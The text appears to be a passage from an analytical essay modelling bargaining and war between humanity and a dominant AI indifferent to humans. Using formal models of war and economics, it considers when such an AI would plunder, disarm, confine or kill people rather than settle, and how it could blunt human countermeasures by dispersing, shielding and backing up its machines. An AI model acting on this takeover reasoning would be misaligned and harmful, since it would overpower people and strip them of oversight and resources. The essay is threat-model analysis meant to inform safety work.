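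How far this can push a state down depends on the worst the other side can do to it in a round of fighting. Slantchev describes the lowest settlement as approaching that worst payoff, but his formula for equally patient states gives the midpoint between the worst payoff and the payoff from peace. Suppose an AI with p = 0.99 and a = 0.01 faces humans who already hold their ceiling of 0.02. If the AI can hold them to nothing during the fighting, they might have to settle for 0.01. If it can hurt them enough to make a round of fighting worth −0.02 to them, the midpoint is zero. (Slantchev sets the worst payoff at zero, so using a negative one extends his formula to outcomes worse than having nothing.) Because these humans hold so little, even fairly mild suffering would be enough to lower the midpoint to zero.

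The same reasoning works in reverse, since a state that can hurt its opponent can obtain more than it already has. Slantchev illustrates this with the French surrender of 1940. France could not hope for much because Germany had destroyed most of its ability to fight back. But the French government could still have fled to Algiers and directed the war from there, which Hitler wanted to avoid. In return for the surrender, Germany promised not to take the French fleet for use in the war, and kept its promise. Slantchev similarly argues that in Kosovo, the casualties of a ground invasion would have given the Yugoslav government some bargaining power even if the invasion had been certain to succeed. NATO denied it that power by attacking from the air. An AI would have the same reason to choose weapons that humans could not fight back against.

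Slantchev's main result is worse for the claim that rational parties settle. Two fully informed states may fight for some time before they agree, because each expects that if it stops first it will have to accept the worst settlement available to it. This cause of war differs from the three that Fearon identified, and it requires neither mistaken beliefs nor an indivisible stake. It is hard to judge how much weight the result deserves, because the same model also allows a peaceful outcome and does not determine which outcome the parties will expect. Slantchev concedes that having so many possible outcomes makes the theory difficult to test.

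The favourable result in the table depends on humans being safe while they negotiate with the AI. When they are safe, the AI must choose between a fair offer and a war that would gain it nothing more. Otherwise, the damage humans would suffer affects the split, as it does in Nash's solution, and their share can fall well below the ceiling.

### An AI with most of the bargaining power

A version of Nash's solution can represent advantages such as patience and speed without modelling each of them. It gives the AI's gain a weight β and the humans' gain a weight 1 − β, and picks the settlement that maximizes the product of the gains, each raised to its weight. Nash's original solution is the case β = 0.5. (Mohseni writes this weight as p, but here p is the AI's chance of winning a war, which is a different thing. An AI could be sure to win a war and still be a poor negotiator.)

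When both sides value shares in proportion to their size, the human share is

h = (1 − β)(1 − p + a) + β(1 − p − c),

or zero if this is negative. At β = 0 humans get the ceiling. As β rises the settlement moves toward the floor. In the example with c = 0.1, humans get 0.075 at β = 0.5 and 0.015 at β = 0.9.

Mohseni considers an AI that does not care about humans but still finds it worthwhile to keep them working. The AI is fully productive only if humans have enough resources to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. He proves that as β approaches 1, the human payoff approaches either what humans would get if bargaining failed or what they get from the share that keeps them productive, whichever is larger. The AI therefore gives humans enough to keep them productive, and gives more only if they would otherwise do better without a deal.

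This can leave humans much worse off than before AI. Mohseni's calculations use a payoff that rises quickly at first and then levels off, with the pre-AI baseline at about 0.63. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that a tenth of all resources would restore the baseline. Suppose also that humans need only a twentieth to keep working, and that a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half their pre-AI payoff. A breakdown would then give them about 0.32 and a twentieth of resources about 0.39, so they get 0.39. If a breakdown would take away only a fifth of their pre-AI payoff, they could hold out for about 0.51, which is still below the baseline. Even an AI that couldn't function without humans might give them no more than these amounts, because needing them raises the most it would concede without obliging it to concede that much.

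Competition among AIs could shift the division in humans' favor. In another of Mohseni's results, two or more AIs bid for the right to work with humans, who can choose only one of them. Each AI raises its bid until winning is worth no more to it than losing, so humans get the full value of their cooperation. But AIs that are copies of one model or run by one developer may bargain as a single party instead of bidding against each other. Conversely, if several human groups can supply the same thing, the AI can make them compete until each gets only its disagreement payoff.

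Even a perfect auction can't raise the human share above the ceiling, because no bidder will offer more for human cooperation than that cooperation is worth to it. A strict ceiling also applies when the AI's only reason to settle is to avoid a war. If p = 0.999 and a = 0.0001, even the best negotiators, with unlimited time and the final offer, could raise the human share from 0 to at most 0.0011.

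## What humans can threaten and what they can offer

In a war, an AI can lose more than the machines that humans destroy. If it relies on human miners, engineers and power-plant operators, it also loses their work. The formula 1 − p + a omits this loss because it is based on the assumption that the AI could use the stake equally well with or without human help.

### The ceiling when the AI needs people

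Let g be the output the AI would lose if humans stopped cooperating with it, as a fraction of the stake. An AI that is certain to win then expects 1 − a − g from a war. It will accept a human share h if the 1 − h left to it is at least that much, so the ceiling on the human share is

a + g.

If a war would destroy a hundredth of the stake and the AI would lose another fifth without human labour, the AI would concede up to 0.21 of the stake. A small chance of defeat raises this only slightly. In general, the most the AI would concede is 1 − p + a + pg, where p is its probability of winning, a is the share destroyed by war, and g is the share lost without human labour. At p = 0.99, this is 0.218.

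Mohseni reaches the same sum in his general result on leverage, of which the earlier case of an AI that needs nothing from humans is one end. He uses these symbols:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human cooperation. In the notation used here, g = 1 − θ.
- γ is the AI's cost of conflict, which corresponds to a, as before.
- x_h is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.

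An AI that does not care about humans will accept a settlement that leaves them better off than before AI only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose humans need a tenth of all resources to regain their pre-AI standard of living, and conflict would cost the AI 0.02. If the AI would lose a tenth of its output without humans (θ = 0.9), the ceiling on their share is 0.12, so a settlement can give them the tenth they need. If it would lose only a twentieth, the ceiling is 0.07, and no settlement the AI would accept gives humans enough.

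The condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because humans also need a minimum share to stay productive. If that minimum is higher than the ceiling, the AI will not grant it, and humans cannot use g as leverage. Suppose humans need a fifth of all resources to stay productive, while g = 0.1 and a = 0.02. The AI would have to give up 0.2 to avoid losing 0.12, so it does without their help. Humans can then threaten only damage, and the AI will concede only about 0.022 to avoid it.

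Mohseni proves all of this within his model, and these results hold however the two sides divide the range. He also proves that the AI's capability has no direct effect on the part of the ceiling that comes from cooperation. An AI that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much from human help, but it could also produce ten times as much alone, so the fraction is the same. Capability matters only if it changes θ or γ. Mohseni assumes that θ rises and γ falls as AI improves, but allows that θ might not rise if new tasks for humans kept appearing.

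### What humans could destroy

Most obviously, humans can threaten to wreck the chips, power supply and communications an AI runs on. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three emergency measures the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. The first two would also do great harm to the people they were meant to protect, and the third is speculative.

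*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants similarly thought that current capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. These are opinions about an invented scenario, and Vermeer co-wrote the report, so it adds only a little to his own analysis. Few others have studied the question. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing such incidents and peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, finds that very little work addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control.

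However, a forum post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, describes another RAND paper as optimistic that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. If that is right, humans would be more likely to survive an attack, which lowers p and c, but the safeguards alone would not give them a way to hurt the AI.

Most of this work is about whether humans could stop an AI, but a measure that fails to do so can still damage it. A strike that wrecked a tenth of the AI's hardware would fail by Vermeer's standard if the AI carried on with the rest. But an AI that expected to lose a tenth of the stake this way would concede up to that much to avoid it. Vermeer also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. His pessimism is therefore mostly evidence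 that p would be high, and weaker evidence about a.

For a threat to work, the AI must also expect humans to carry it out. Vermeer argues that a pulse attack would make sense only if it harmed the AI's ability to threaten humanity more than it harmed humanity's ability to respond. Humans who expect to survive a settlement might well prefer a bad one to destroying their own power grid, and the AI can see this, but humans who expect to die have no such reason to hold back. The threat is therefore more believable against an AI that plans to kill everyone than against one that wants to take most of what humans own and leave them alive.

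Humans would also have to know whom to punish. In the RAND exercise, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. If the AI thinks humans have a 50% chance of identifying it as the attacker, it expects half as much damage from retaliation as it would if identification were certain.

### Delay

Even if humans could not destroy much, they might still slow the AI down. Suppose the AI expects a steady output forever and values each year's output at 0.95 times the previous year's. A war that stopped all production for a year would reduce the stake by 5%, whether the AI makes a thousand paperclips a year or a trillion.

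Delay is a good threat only if the AI is impatient. An AI that valued next year's output at 0.9999 times this year's would lose only 0.0001 of the stake from a one-year delay.

### Other AIs and other states

An AI that fights humans might lose more to a third party than to the humans. Suppose a war would do the AI direct damage of only 0.001 of the stake, but would leave it exposed for a while, with a 2 percent chance that a rival AI or a well-armed state seizes half the stake from it. That risk is an average loss of 0.01, ten times the direct damage. It raises the ceiling on the human share from 0.001 to 0.011, even though humans are no stronger.

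This works only if the rival stays out of any deal. If two AIs could each exploit the other's war with humans, both would gain by agreeing to attack together and split the proceeds. Other states might also respond by attacking each other. Vermeer warns that nuclear-armed countries could mistake an American pulse attack on an AI for the start of a nuclear war. Such fighting would greatly increase human losses and might not harm the AI at all.

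An AI might also have reason to fear AIs of its own making. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) describes a model in which stronger agents take what weaker ones have. An AI that wants to make paperclips begins with no power and can gain it only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would then be the stronger of the two and would take all the resources. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it never switches the second AI on.

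Gans's result depends on the AI being unable to improve itself except by creating other AIs with different goals. An AI that could improve itself directly, or build assistants that shared its goals, would not have this problem. The argument also concerns an AI that is still seeking power. It might explain why a dominant AI never appears, but it gives an already dominant AI little reason to make concessions.

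### A fixed loss and a growing stake

Mohseni expects γ to fall toward zero because damage that stays fixed while the AI's output grows is a shrinking fraction of that output.

By contrast, the output lost when humans destroy machines grows as the machines become more productive. If humans can wreck a twentieth of the AI's factories, a is 0.05 whether each factory makes one paperclip an hour or a million.

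The stronger reason to expect a to fall is that a more capable AI could disperse and shield its machines, keep backups, and repair damage faster. Vermeer similarly warns that an AI with shielded robots or backed-up systems might recover from an attack that had crippled humanity. With such defences in place, humans could no longer wreck a twentieth of the factories, so a would fall whatever the size of the stake.

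Some of the AI's growth might also come from resources that humans do not dispute. Suppose an AI will mine asteroids worth 10,000 units to it whoever gets the land on Earth, and the land it disputes with humans is worth 20. A war that did 5 units of damage would destroy a tiny part of everything the AI will own, but 5 units is a quarter of the land's value, so the AI would give up a quarter of the land to avoid the war. If the war also delayed the mining enough to lose the AI a thousandth of the asteroids' value, it would lose another 10 units, half the value of the land. An AI with a lot to do elsewhere might therefore find its losses from a small war on Earth large compared with what it could win. But if the dispute is over everything, including the asteroids, the 5 units are again a tiny part of the stake.

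### Trade with a more capable partner

Mohseni points out that an AI that spares humans only because they could damage it would be better off if humans did not exist. Such an AI has a strong reason to disarm them when it can. But if the AI gains from human work, it also has a reason to keep the people who do that work.

The AI may gain from trading with humans even if it does every job better than they do. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 1,000 units of engineering design or 100 kilograms of zinc, while an hour of human work can produce 1 unit of design or 1 kilogram of zinc. For each kilogram of zinc, the AI gives up 10 units of design and a human gives up 1. If the AI trades 5 units of design for each kilogram of zinc humans make, both sides gain. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a skilled surgeon might pay someone else to do the typing, even if the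 surgeon types faster.

The standard argument assumes that both sides keep the resources they started with, but an AI might be able to take the humans' resources. Suppose the food, land and energy that support an hour of human work could instead run a computer for a twentieth of an hour. The computer would produce 50 units of design in that time, whereas getting a kilogram of zinc from the human saves the AI only 10 units. The AI would do better to take the resources and make the zinc itself.

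Comparative advantage therefore shows that g is greater than zero, but not that human work is worth more to the AI than the resources humans use. Noah Smith, an economics writer, uses comparative advantage to argue that people may keep well-paid jobs, but his argument relies on a limit to the total amount of AI. According to Mohseni, Smith concedes that if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be advantageous to starve humans to make more AI. Mohseni compares this to what happened to working animals in the United States, where the number of horses and mules fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Horses could presumably still do some useful work, but it was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

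Automation would reduce the value of human cooperation and also make conquest more profitable. In a rich country today, most of the value of production comes from people, and a conqueror who wants their output has to keep them alive and get them to work. If machines produced nearly everything, most of the value would be in land, ore and equipment, which an AI might take without much damage.

### Rights to own and to contract

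In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose raising g by law. An AI that cannot own anything or hold anyone to a promise has little to gain from working with humans. Rights to make contracts and hold property would let it sell its work, keep what it earned, and expect further trades. It would lose all of those trades if it went to war. Property might also raise a, because humans could confiscate any money the AI kept in human banks.

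These rights would help most where both sides would gain from trade but have no safe way to arrange it. For example, an AI might be willing to do useful research in return for computing time, but refuse because nobody could make the humans provide it. A legal right to the agreed computing time would solve that problem.

Rights cannot make human goods more valuable to an AI than what it could produce with the same resources. Mohseni argues that rights support repeated trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the agreement, and that the gains from trade vanish once it no longer needs humans. Salib and Goldstein leave the most powerful systems out of their argument, which is consistent with this. Their proposal would plausibly increase the benefits of peace for an AI that still depends on people, but it gives a fully independent AI almost no reason to keep the peace.

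### Taxing instead of plundering

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic about an AI that humans cannot punish. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. If a government can punish theft and would find it worthwhile, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

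He begins with a world where no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. Humans can respond to theft by moving part of their zinc production to an area whose AI steals less. The local AI therefore has a reason to take only a moderate amount, so that they don't leave.

In the next version, humans have nowhere to go, but they can still produce less. People who have lost everything have little reason to make more zinc for the AI to take. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure ruler might tax his subjects instead of robbing them.

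The same condition decides both cases. Let S be what the AI gets in the first period if it takes everything, and s what it can get in each period after that. Let T be what it can get in every period by taxing moderately. (S here is loot from theft, not the size of the stake.) The AI's patience is δ, the value it places on a unit of zinc in the next period compared with a unit now. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI, and plundering is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

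δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted value of what the AI loses when its takings fall from S to s, and the right side is the extra zinc it gets now by plundering.

Suppose S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1. The AI taxes if δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.8, taxing is worth 20 and plundering is worth 14. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and plundering is worth 11, so the AI takes everything at once.

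If a period is a year, very few long-term planners would fail this test. Thompson expects an AI to pass it easily, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by building them to care only about the short term, so that they will not seek power or resist being switched off. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would plunder. Even an AI that cared a great deal about the future of paperclips might take the 10 units if it expected its developer to replace it next month.

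Avoiding plunder is a low standard. Whether or not humans can flee to a rival, the AI never trades with them, because taking a moderate amount always brings it more. He accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery. A patient AI that owned humans would give them food, health care and education if this increased what it could extract from them. This gives them some protection against pointless cruelty, but not against losing nearly everything, and it does not cover people whose work is worth less than the cost of supporting them.

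### Producing only on credit

Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take from humans. It has no future tax income to protect, so it will steal anything humans produce in advance. Humans can respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI can then steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay them for zinc they have not yet made.

The AI will pay in advance if its patience between payment and delivery, which Thompson calls β, is at least I/E. E is the value to the AI of getting the zinc through trade, and I is the value of ignoring humans and spending its effort elsewhere. If E = 5 and I = 3, β must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI leaves the humans alone, and they stay at subsistence. Humans who have been paid will deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what they have.

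This is an ingenious way for weak people to trade with a strong thief, and Thompson adapts it from research on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. It works in the model partly because the AI cannot take back its payment once the humans have made the zinc. That assumption is reasonable if the payment was food or medicine that people have already used, but much less so if it was machinery. The model also assumes that the AI cannot force people to work. If it could hurt them a little after every refusal, as in Slantchev's model of war, it might get its zinc without paying.

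Humans would also have to refuse together. If one country will mine zinc without an advance, the AI doesn't need to pay another. Mohseni identifies this problem with identical suppliers, who compete until each gets only its disagreement payoff.

### When machines can replace human producers

Thompson's condition assumes that T is greater than s, meaning that an AI that has plundered humans gets less in later periods than it would have got by taxing them. This assumption seems safe while humans do the mining. But if the AI can send in machines after taking the mines, s includes whatever the machines produce. In the table, S stays at 10 and T at 4 while s rises.

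| Takings in each period after plunder (s) | Smallest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | None |

Once s reaches 4, the AI does better by plundering no matter how patient it is, because plunder gives it more in the first period and at least as much in every later one. At s = 5, a patient AI has even more reason to plunder, since it gets an extra unit in each later period.

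Competition between AIs fails to give humans leverage for the same reason. People who flee to a rival's territory take their labour but leave the ore behind. If machines can mine it, the local AI loses little when the people go and might prefer them to leave. Withholding output fails too. If machines reduce the value of human zinc to the AI from 5 to 2.5 while ignoring humans is still worth 3, the AI would never pay in advance, since β would have to be greater than 1. It may then take the humans' land rather than ignore them, because the land is now worth taking.

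Thompson argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal. That is true if the AI has no use for anything humans have. But an AI can stop needing human workers and still want the land and energy that humans use, and Thompson says little about this case. He is more concerned that a self-sufficient AI might harm humans as a side effect, for example by polluting, and he suggests that humans could pay it to stop. The greater the harm, he argues, the more reason they have to find a way to pay. But they would also need something the AI wanted and could not take.

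Thompson thinks a stronger AI would still value human output, mainly because of comparative advantage. He suggests that the AI's computing power might be better used for interstellar engineering than for making zinc. This argument works if computing power is scarce and humans use few resources that could produce more of it. If the AI can turn humans' land and energy into computing power, it doesn't have to choose between zinc and engineering.

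Thompson shows that a powerful, indifferent AI would not necessarily take everything. He claims that catastrophe also requires the AI to be impatient, but this is true only as long as humans are worth more to it as producers than anything it could replace them with.

### How far AI still needs people

In 2026, people still build the power stations, run the chip factories and maintain the data centres that AI systems need. An AI that tried to do without people now would soon stop working. For this reason g looks very large, but its size depends on which human tasks the AI cannot replace and how long it would take to replace the others.

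The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to this. Suppose AI did 99 percent of the tasks in chipmaking, and only a few thousand human technicians could do the rest. If the technicians stopped work, chip production would stop, and g could be close to 1. Once machines learned the last few tasks, g could fall almost to zero, although AI's share of the work would have risen by only one percentage point.

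The same caution applies to AI research. If AI systems led most of this research, they would need fewer human researchers but would still need chips and electricity. The change would affect g mainly through what the research made possible, such as better robots. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on humans for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. He thinks two developments would end this dependence: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing.

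Even an AI that depends completely on people today might not concede much to keep them. Suppose it had enough robots and spare parts to build its own supply chain, but would produce nothing for the five years this took. If it valued each year's output at 0.99 times that of the year before, it would lose about 0.05 of the stake by waiting. At 0.999, it would lose about 0.005. Human cooperation is worth only the time it saves such an AI, so it is worth little to a patient one. By contrast, patience makes Thompson's AI less likely to plunder, because he assumes that nothing can ever replace the human producers.

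If the AI could not build that supply chain, it would lose everything without human cooperation, and g would be 1. The size of g therefore depends largely on whether an AI could keep its existing machines running long enough to replace the people who make new ones. Vermeer assumes, for the extreme case he studies, that the AI can survive without human maintainers. If it couldn't, waiting for it to break down might work better than any of the measures he examines.

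This kind of leverage belongs to whoever controls what the AI needs, which may not be humanity as a whole. Mohseni applies this point to proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. In one of his worked examples, a small group controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. The group stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI does not care about humans at all. Everyone else loses that security much earlier, unless the AI cares about them or the group chooses to share what it gets.

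## When peace costs more than fighting, or demands are misjudged

The ceilings worked out so far assume that the AI loses nothing in a settlement beyond the share it gives up. If it also loses a lot by keeping the peace, it may prefer war even when humans ask for very little. Bargaining can also fail when an acceptable division exists, because humans who don't know the most the AI would concede may ask for more.

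### The cost of keeping the peace

An AI at peace would share the world with people who could still do it harm. It might have to monitor them, put up with delays to its own plans, or run the risk that they build a rival AI. Let k be the total cost of all this, as a fraction of the stake. An AI that is certain to win gets 1 − h − k from a settlement and 1 − a − g from a war, so it will settle only if

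h + k ≤ a + g.

The human share can therefore be at most a + g − k. When k exceeds a + g, the bargaining range is empty, and the AI would rather fight even if humans offered it everything.

Even very small costs can make the AI prefer war to any peace deal. Suppose war would cost the AI a thousandth of the stake (a = 0.001), it needs nothing from humans (g = 0), and peace would cost it two thousandths (k = 0.002). War leaves it with 0.999 of the stake, while peace leaves it with only 0.998 even if humans take nothing. Peace could cost this much without any spending on guards or cameras. If humans at peace had a 1 percent chance of building an AI that took a fifth of the stake, that risk alone would make k = 0.002.

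A chance of human victory raises the ceiling a little. When p is less than 1, the ceiling is 1 − p + a + pg − k. In the example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the AI losing would raise the ceiling from below zero to zero, so the AI would accept total surrender but nothing less.

Wei Dai made a similar point in the exchange with Barnett. On this view, perhaps the most likely cause of a war is that no way of keeping the peace would convince both sides without using up all the gains from avoiding war.

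### Iraq and the price of containment

Political scientists discussed the idea that peace can be too expensive before it was applied to AI. Powell observed in 2006 that many models of war leave out the cost of maintaining armed forces. When a model includes that cost, a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, tried to show that real wars have started this way. He argues that peace seems to waste little in the standard model only because nothing but fighting can destroy value in that model. His main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which is useful here because hardly anyone doubted which side would win.

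After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, inspections, no-fly zones and troops stationed nearby. In Coe's model, the United States decides in each period whether to pay for containment, and whether to attack or offer a settlement. Iraq accepts the offer or fights. If it accepts, it can secretly try to build nuclear weapons. Coe assumes that Iraq would try if nobody contained it, that the United States would rather fight than let it try freely, and that no concession the United States was willing to make would get Iraq to comply honestly. He also assumes that containment works well enough for Iraq to get no more than it would expect from a war. Under these assumptions, war happens if and only if containment costs more than war.

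Coe argues that the cost of containing Iraq rose during the 1990s as other countries began to evade the sanctions, while the expected cost of war fell because Iraq's army decayed and American forces improved. The figures he cites are less decisive than his account suggests. Using only information available before the invasion, the economists Davis, Murphy and Topel put the cost of containment at $300 billion to $700 billion and the cost of war at $100 billion to $870 billion. The economist William Nordhaus put the cost of war at about $100 billion to $2 trillion. These ranges overlap so much that either option could have been cheaper, and they leave out diplomatic and political harm. Coe concedes that the decision depended on which option the people in power believed was cheaper. He also thinks the war would not have happened without the attacks of September 11, 2001, which made the American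 public willing to consider it.

A costly peace is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of this war. The case also shows how much k can depend on what the stronger side fears. Iraq had set its weapons programmes aside in the hope of getting the sanctions lifted, but American intelligence kept receiving reports that its nuclear programme was active. Peace with humans who did not intend to build a rival AI could likewise be costly if the AI could not be sure of their intentions.

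### Why humans might be unable to pay for peace

Coe's test compares both sides' combined cost of peace with their combined cost of war. If peace costs less, the side that gains more from it can compensate the other. Humans facing a dominant AI may not be able to do this. In the earlier example (a = 0.001, k = 0.002), if a war would cost humans c = 0.5, the two sides would together lose 0.501 in a war and only 0.002 in peace, so by Coe's test they should settle. But the AI is 0.001 worse off in peace than in war even if it gets the whole stake, and humans who have given up the whole stake have nothing left to compensate it with.

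Coe's conclusion that outsiders should not always try to prevent a war also fails here. He reasons that when peace costs more than war in total, fighting leaves at least one side better off and perhaps both. In the example, the AI gains 0.001 from a war, and humans lose half of what the stake is worth to them.

Humans could still help by reducing the burden that peace places on the AI. Coe notes that Iraq could reassure the United States by opening its sites to inspectors. If humans dismantled their own AI laboratories and paid for the inspections themselves, they might reduce k from 0.002 to 0.0005. The AI would then settle and concede up to 0.0005.

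### A permanent cost against a single loss

The AI bears the cost of a war once, but it may have to guard against humans for as long as they exist. Suppose guarding takes a thousandth of the AI's output every year, so that k = 0.001 however patient the AI is. In the earlier example of delay, a war that stopped production for a year cost an impatient AI 0.05 of the stake and a very patient one 0.0001. The impatient AI would concede up to 0.049 to avoid fighting. The patient AI would lose less from war than from peace, so no settlement with it is possible. Patience therefore makes war more likely here, although it made Thompson's AI less likely to plunder.

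But after ten years, say, the AI might be so far ahead that nothing humans could build would threaten it. A patient AI would lose only about a millionth of the stake by guarding against humans for ten years, so peace would again be better for it than war. The argument that peace could be worse than war is strongest if the AI expects humans to remain dangerous indefinitely, which would be odd for a dominant AI that is still improving.

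As the AI's output grows, some costs of peace, such as the equipment needed to watch eight billion people, become a smaller fraction of the stake. The risk of losing a fifth of everything to a rival does not shrink in the same way, because the loss grows with the stake. If k and a both fall as the AI improves, the range stays open only if k stays below a, and the model doesn't guarantee that.

### Trade and weapons

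Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, weigh the cost of peace against the benefits of trade. In their model, two countries arm themselves and then either fight or settle. War ends trade and can destroy resources, but it secures the winner's gains and removes the need to arm later. In the notation used here, the AI weighs the benefits of trade, g, against the cost of peace, k. With a = 0.001 and k = 0.002, an AI that would lose a twentieth of its output without humans (g = 0.05) would concede up to 0.049.

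As the AI's need for people declines, the bargaining range closes before g reaches zero, at g = 0.001 in this example. Below that point, the AI would still gain slightly from human work, but less than it would give up to keep the peace.

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter the other state, but paying for them makes the status quo less attractive and war more tempting. Something similar could happen if humans armed themselves against an AI. Suppose new weapons would raise the AI's cost of war from 0.001 to 0.003, but would also make it spend more on peacetime defense, raising k from 0.0005 to 0.0035. The AI would have conceded up to 0.0005 before the weapons, but afterwards it would rather fight. The best weapons for humans would hurt the AI badly in a war but add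 little to its peacetime costs, such as a means of retaliation that would give humans no advantage in starting a war.

### Disarming humans instead of killing them

If an AI finds peace with free, armed humans too costly, it could disarm or confine them rather than kill them, and this might cost less. Coe's Iraq model allows for this, since the victorious United States governs the country itself or installs leaders it likes rather than getting rid of the Iraqis. Killing everyone could well cost the AI more than confining them, because people who expect to die are more likely to fight back.

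Suppose the AI would lose 0.001 by killing everyone, 0.002 by living with armed humans, and 0.0003 by guarding humans who had agreed to disarm. The AI would prefer the agreement to a war and would concede up to 0.0007 to get it. Humans would accept, because the least they would settle for is zero.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a high k makes extinction inevitable, but the peace it describes is grim. Humans would give up their weapons, and probably their chip factories and data centres too, and would live under permanent surveillance. Their share, at most 0.0007 of the stake, would have to cover all their food, land and energy. If that were less than m, the smallest share on which they could survive, they would die anyway. In bargaining theory this is a peaceful settlement because nobody fights, but in ordinary language it is a takeover, and it is close to the disempowerment that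 Barnett thought a compromise would avoid.

The reply also assumes that the AI needs human consent. If it could disarm people by force for 0.0002 and then kill them at almost no further cost, its cost of war would fall from 0.001 to 0.0002. Guarding them would still cost 0.0003, so the range would be empty again. Humans therefore benefit from being easy to overpower without bloodshed only if the AI has some reason to keep them alive afterwards.

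### Asking for too much

Even if we ignore k and assume that some division would satisfy both sides, humans still have to find it. Fearon's first explanation for war was that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and Powell describes the resulting choice as a trade-off between risk and return. A side that concedes less keeps more if the other accepts, but the other is more likely to refuse and fight.

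The simplest model of this has an AI that is certain to win, needs nothing from humans, and knows its own cost of war, a. Humans know only that a lies somewhere between 0 and A, with every value equally likely. They make one demand, h. The AI accepts if h is no larger than a, and otherwise it fights. A demand of h therefore leads to war with probability h/A. Humans get h if the AI accepts and −c if it fights, so on average they get

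h(1 − h/A) − c(h/A).

This is largest at

h = (A − c)/2,

or at zero if c is greater than A. The table uses A = 0.02, so the AI would concede between nothing and a fiftieth of the stake.

| Human losses in a war (c) | Best demand | Probability of war | Average human payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.005 | 0.0075 | 0.375 | 0.0028 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.00125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0025 | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
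| 0.02 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Humans who would lose only a hundredth of what the stake is worth to them by fighting should demand 0.005 of the stake and accept a one-in-four chance of war. If war follows, they were unlucky rather than mistaken, because they could not have known that the AI's cost of fighting was so low.

For humans who might all die, c is closer to 1. Even a demand of 0.0001 would then be a bad idea, because its 0.5 percent chance of war creates an expected loss of 0.005, about fifty times the possible gain. Fully rational humans with much to lose therefore keep the peace by asking for nothing. Making the final offer gains them nothing, although it would win them the whole range if they knew a.

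The AI cannot easily solve this by revealing its cost. An AI with a = 0.015 would do better if humans believed a was zero, so it has the same reason to claim zero cost as an AI whose cost is zero.

However, humans need to know only the minimum possible value of a. If they could establish that any war would cost the AI at least 0.005, they could safely demand 0.005, even at c = 1. Research that established such a minimum would raise the human share without making humans stronger.

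A known chance of human victory has the same effect. If both sides agree that humans would win one war in a hundred, humans can safely ask for 0.01 of the stake. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes a more general result: when the two sides agree on the odds and are unsure only about each other's costs, dividing the stake in proportion to military strength is better for both than war, whatever those costs are. A mediator who proposed that division could guarantee peace. If the AI is sure to win, however, the proportional share for humans is zero.

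Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Baliga and Sjöström explain that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee peace in general, because a strong side will only accept a large share, and a weak side will pretend to be strong unless doing so risks war. But this matters less for humans who would lose a great deal by fighting. If c = 0.5, they would rather have nothing than fight, whether the AI has a 90 or a 99 percent chance of winning, so they can surrender without first finding out which AI they are facing.

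Two complications make surrender less reliable than this suggests. First, the people who make the demand may not be the people who would suffer. Leaders who expected to survive in a bunker might have c = 0.01 and demand 0.005, while the rest of the population, at c = 1, faced a 25 percent chance of losing everything for half a percent of the stake. Second, peace has a cost, k. If k = 0.002 and a is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.02, there is a 10 percent chance that a is smaller than k, in which case the AI would attack even if humans asked for nothing.

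### Humans who think they could win

Real people may not be this cautious. In Wei Dai's example, an AI puts its chance of winning at 99 percent and humans put theirs at 50 percent. Each side then demands more than the other will grant. If war costs the AI a = 0.001, it would concede at most 0.011. Humans who believed a war would cost them 0.1 would refuse anything below 0.4.

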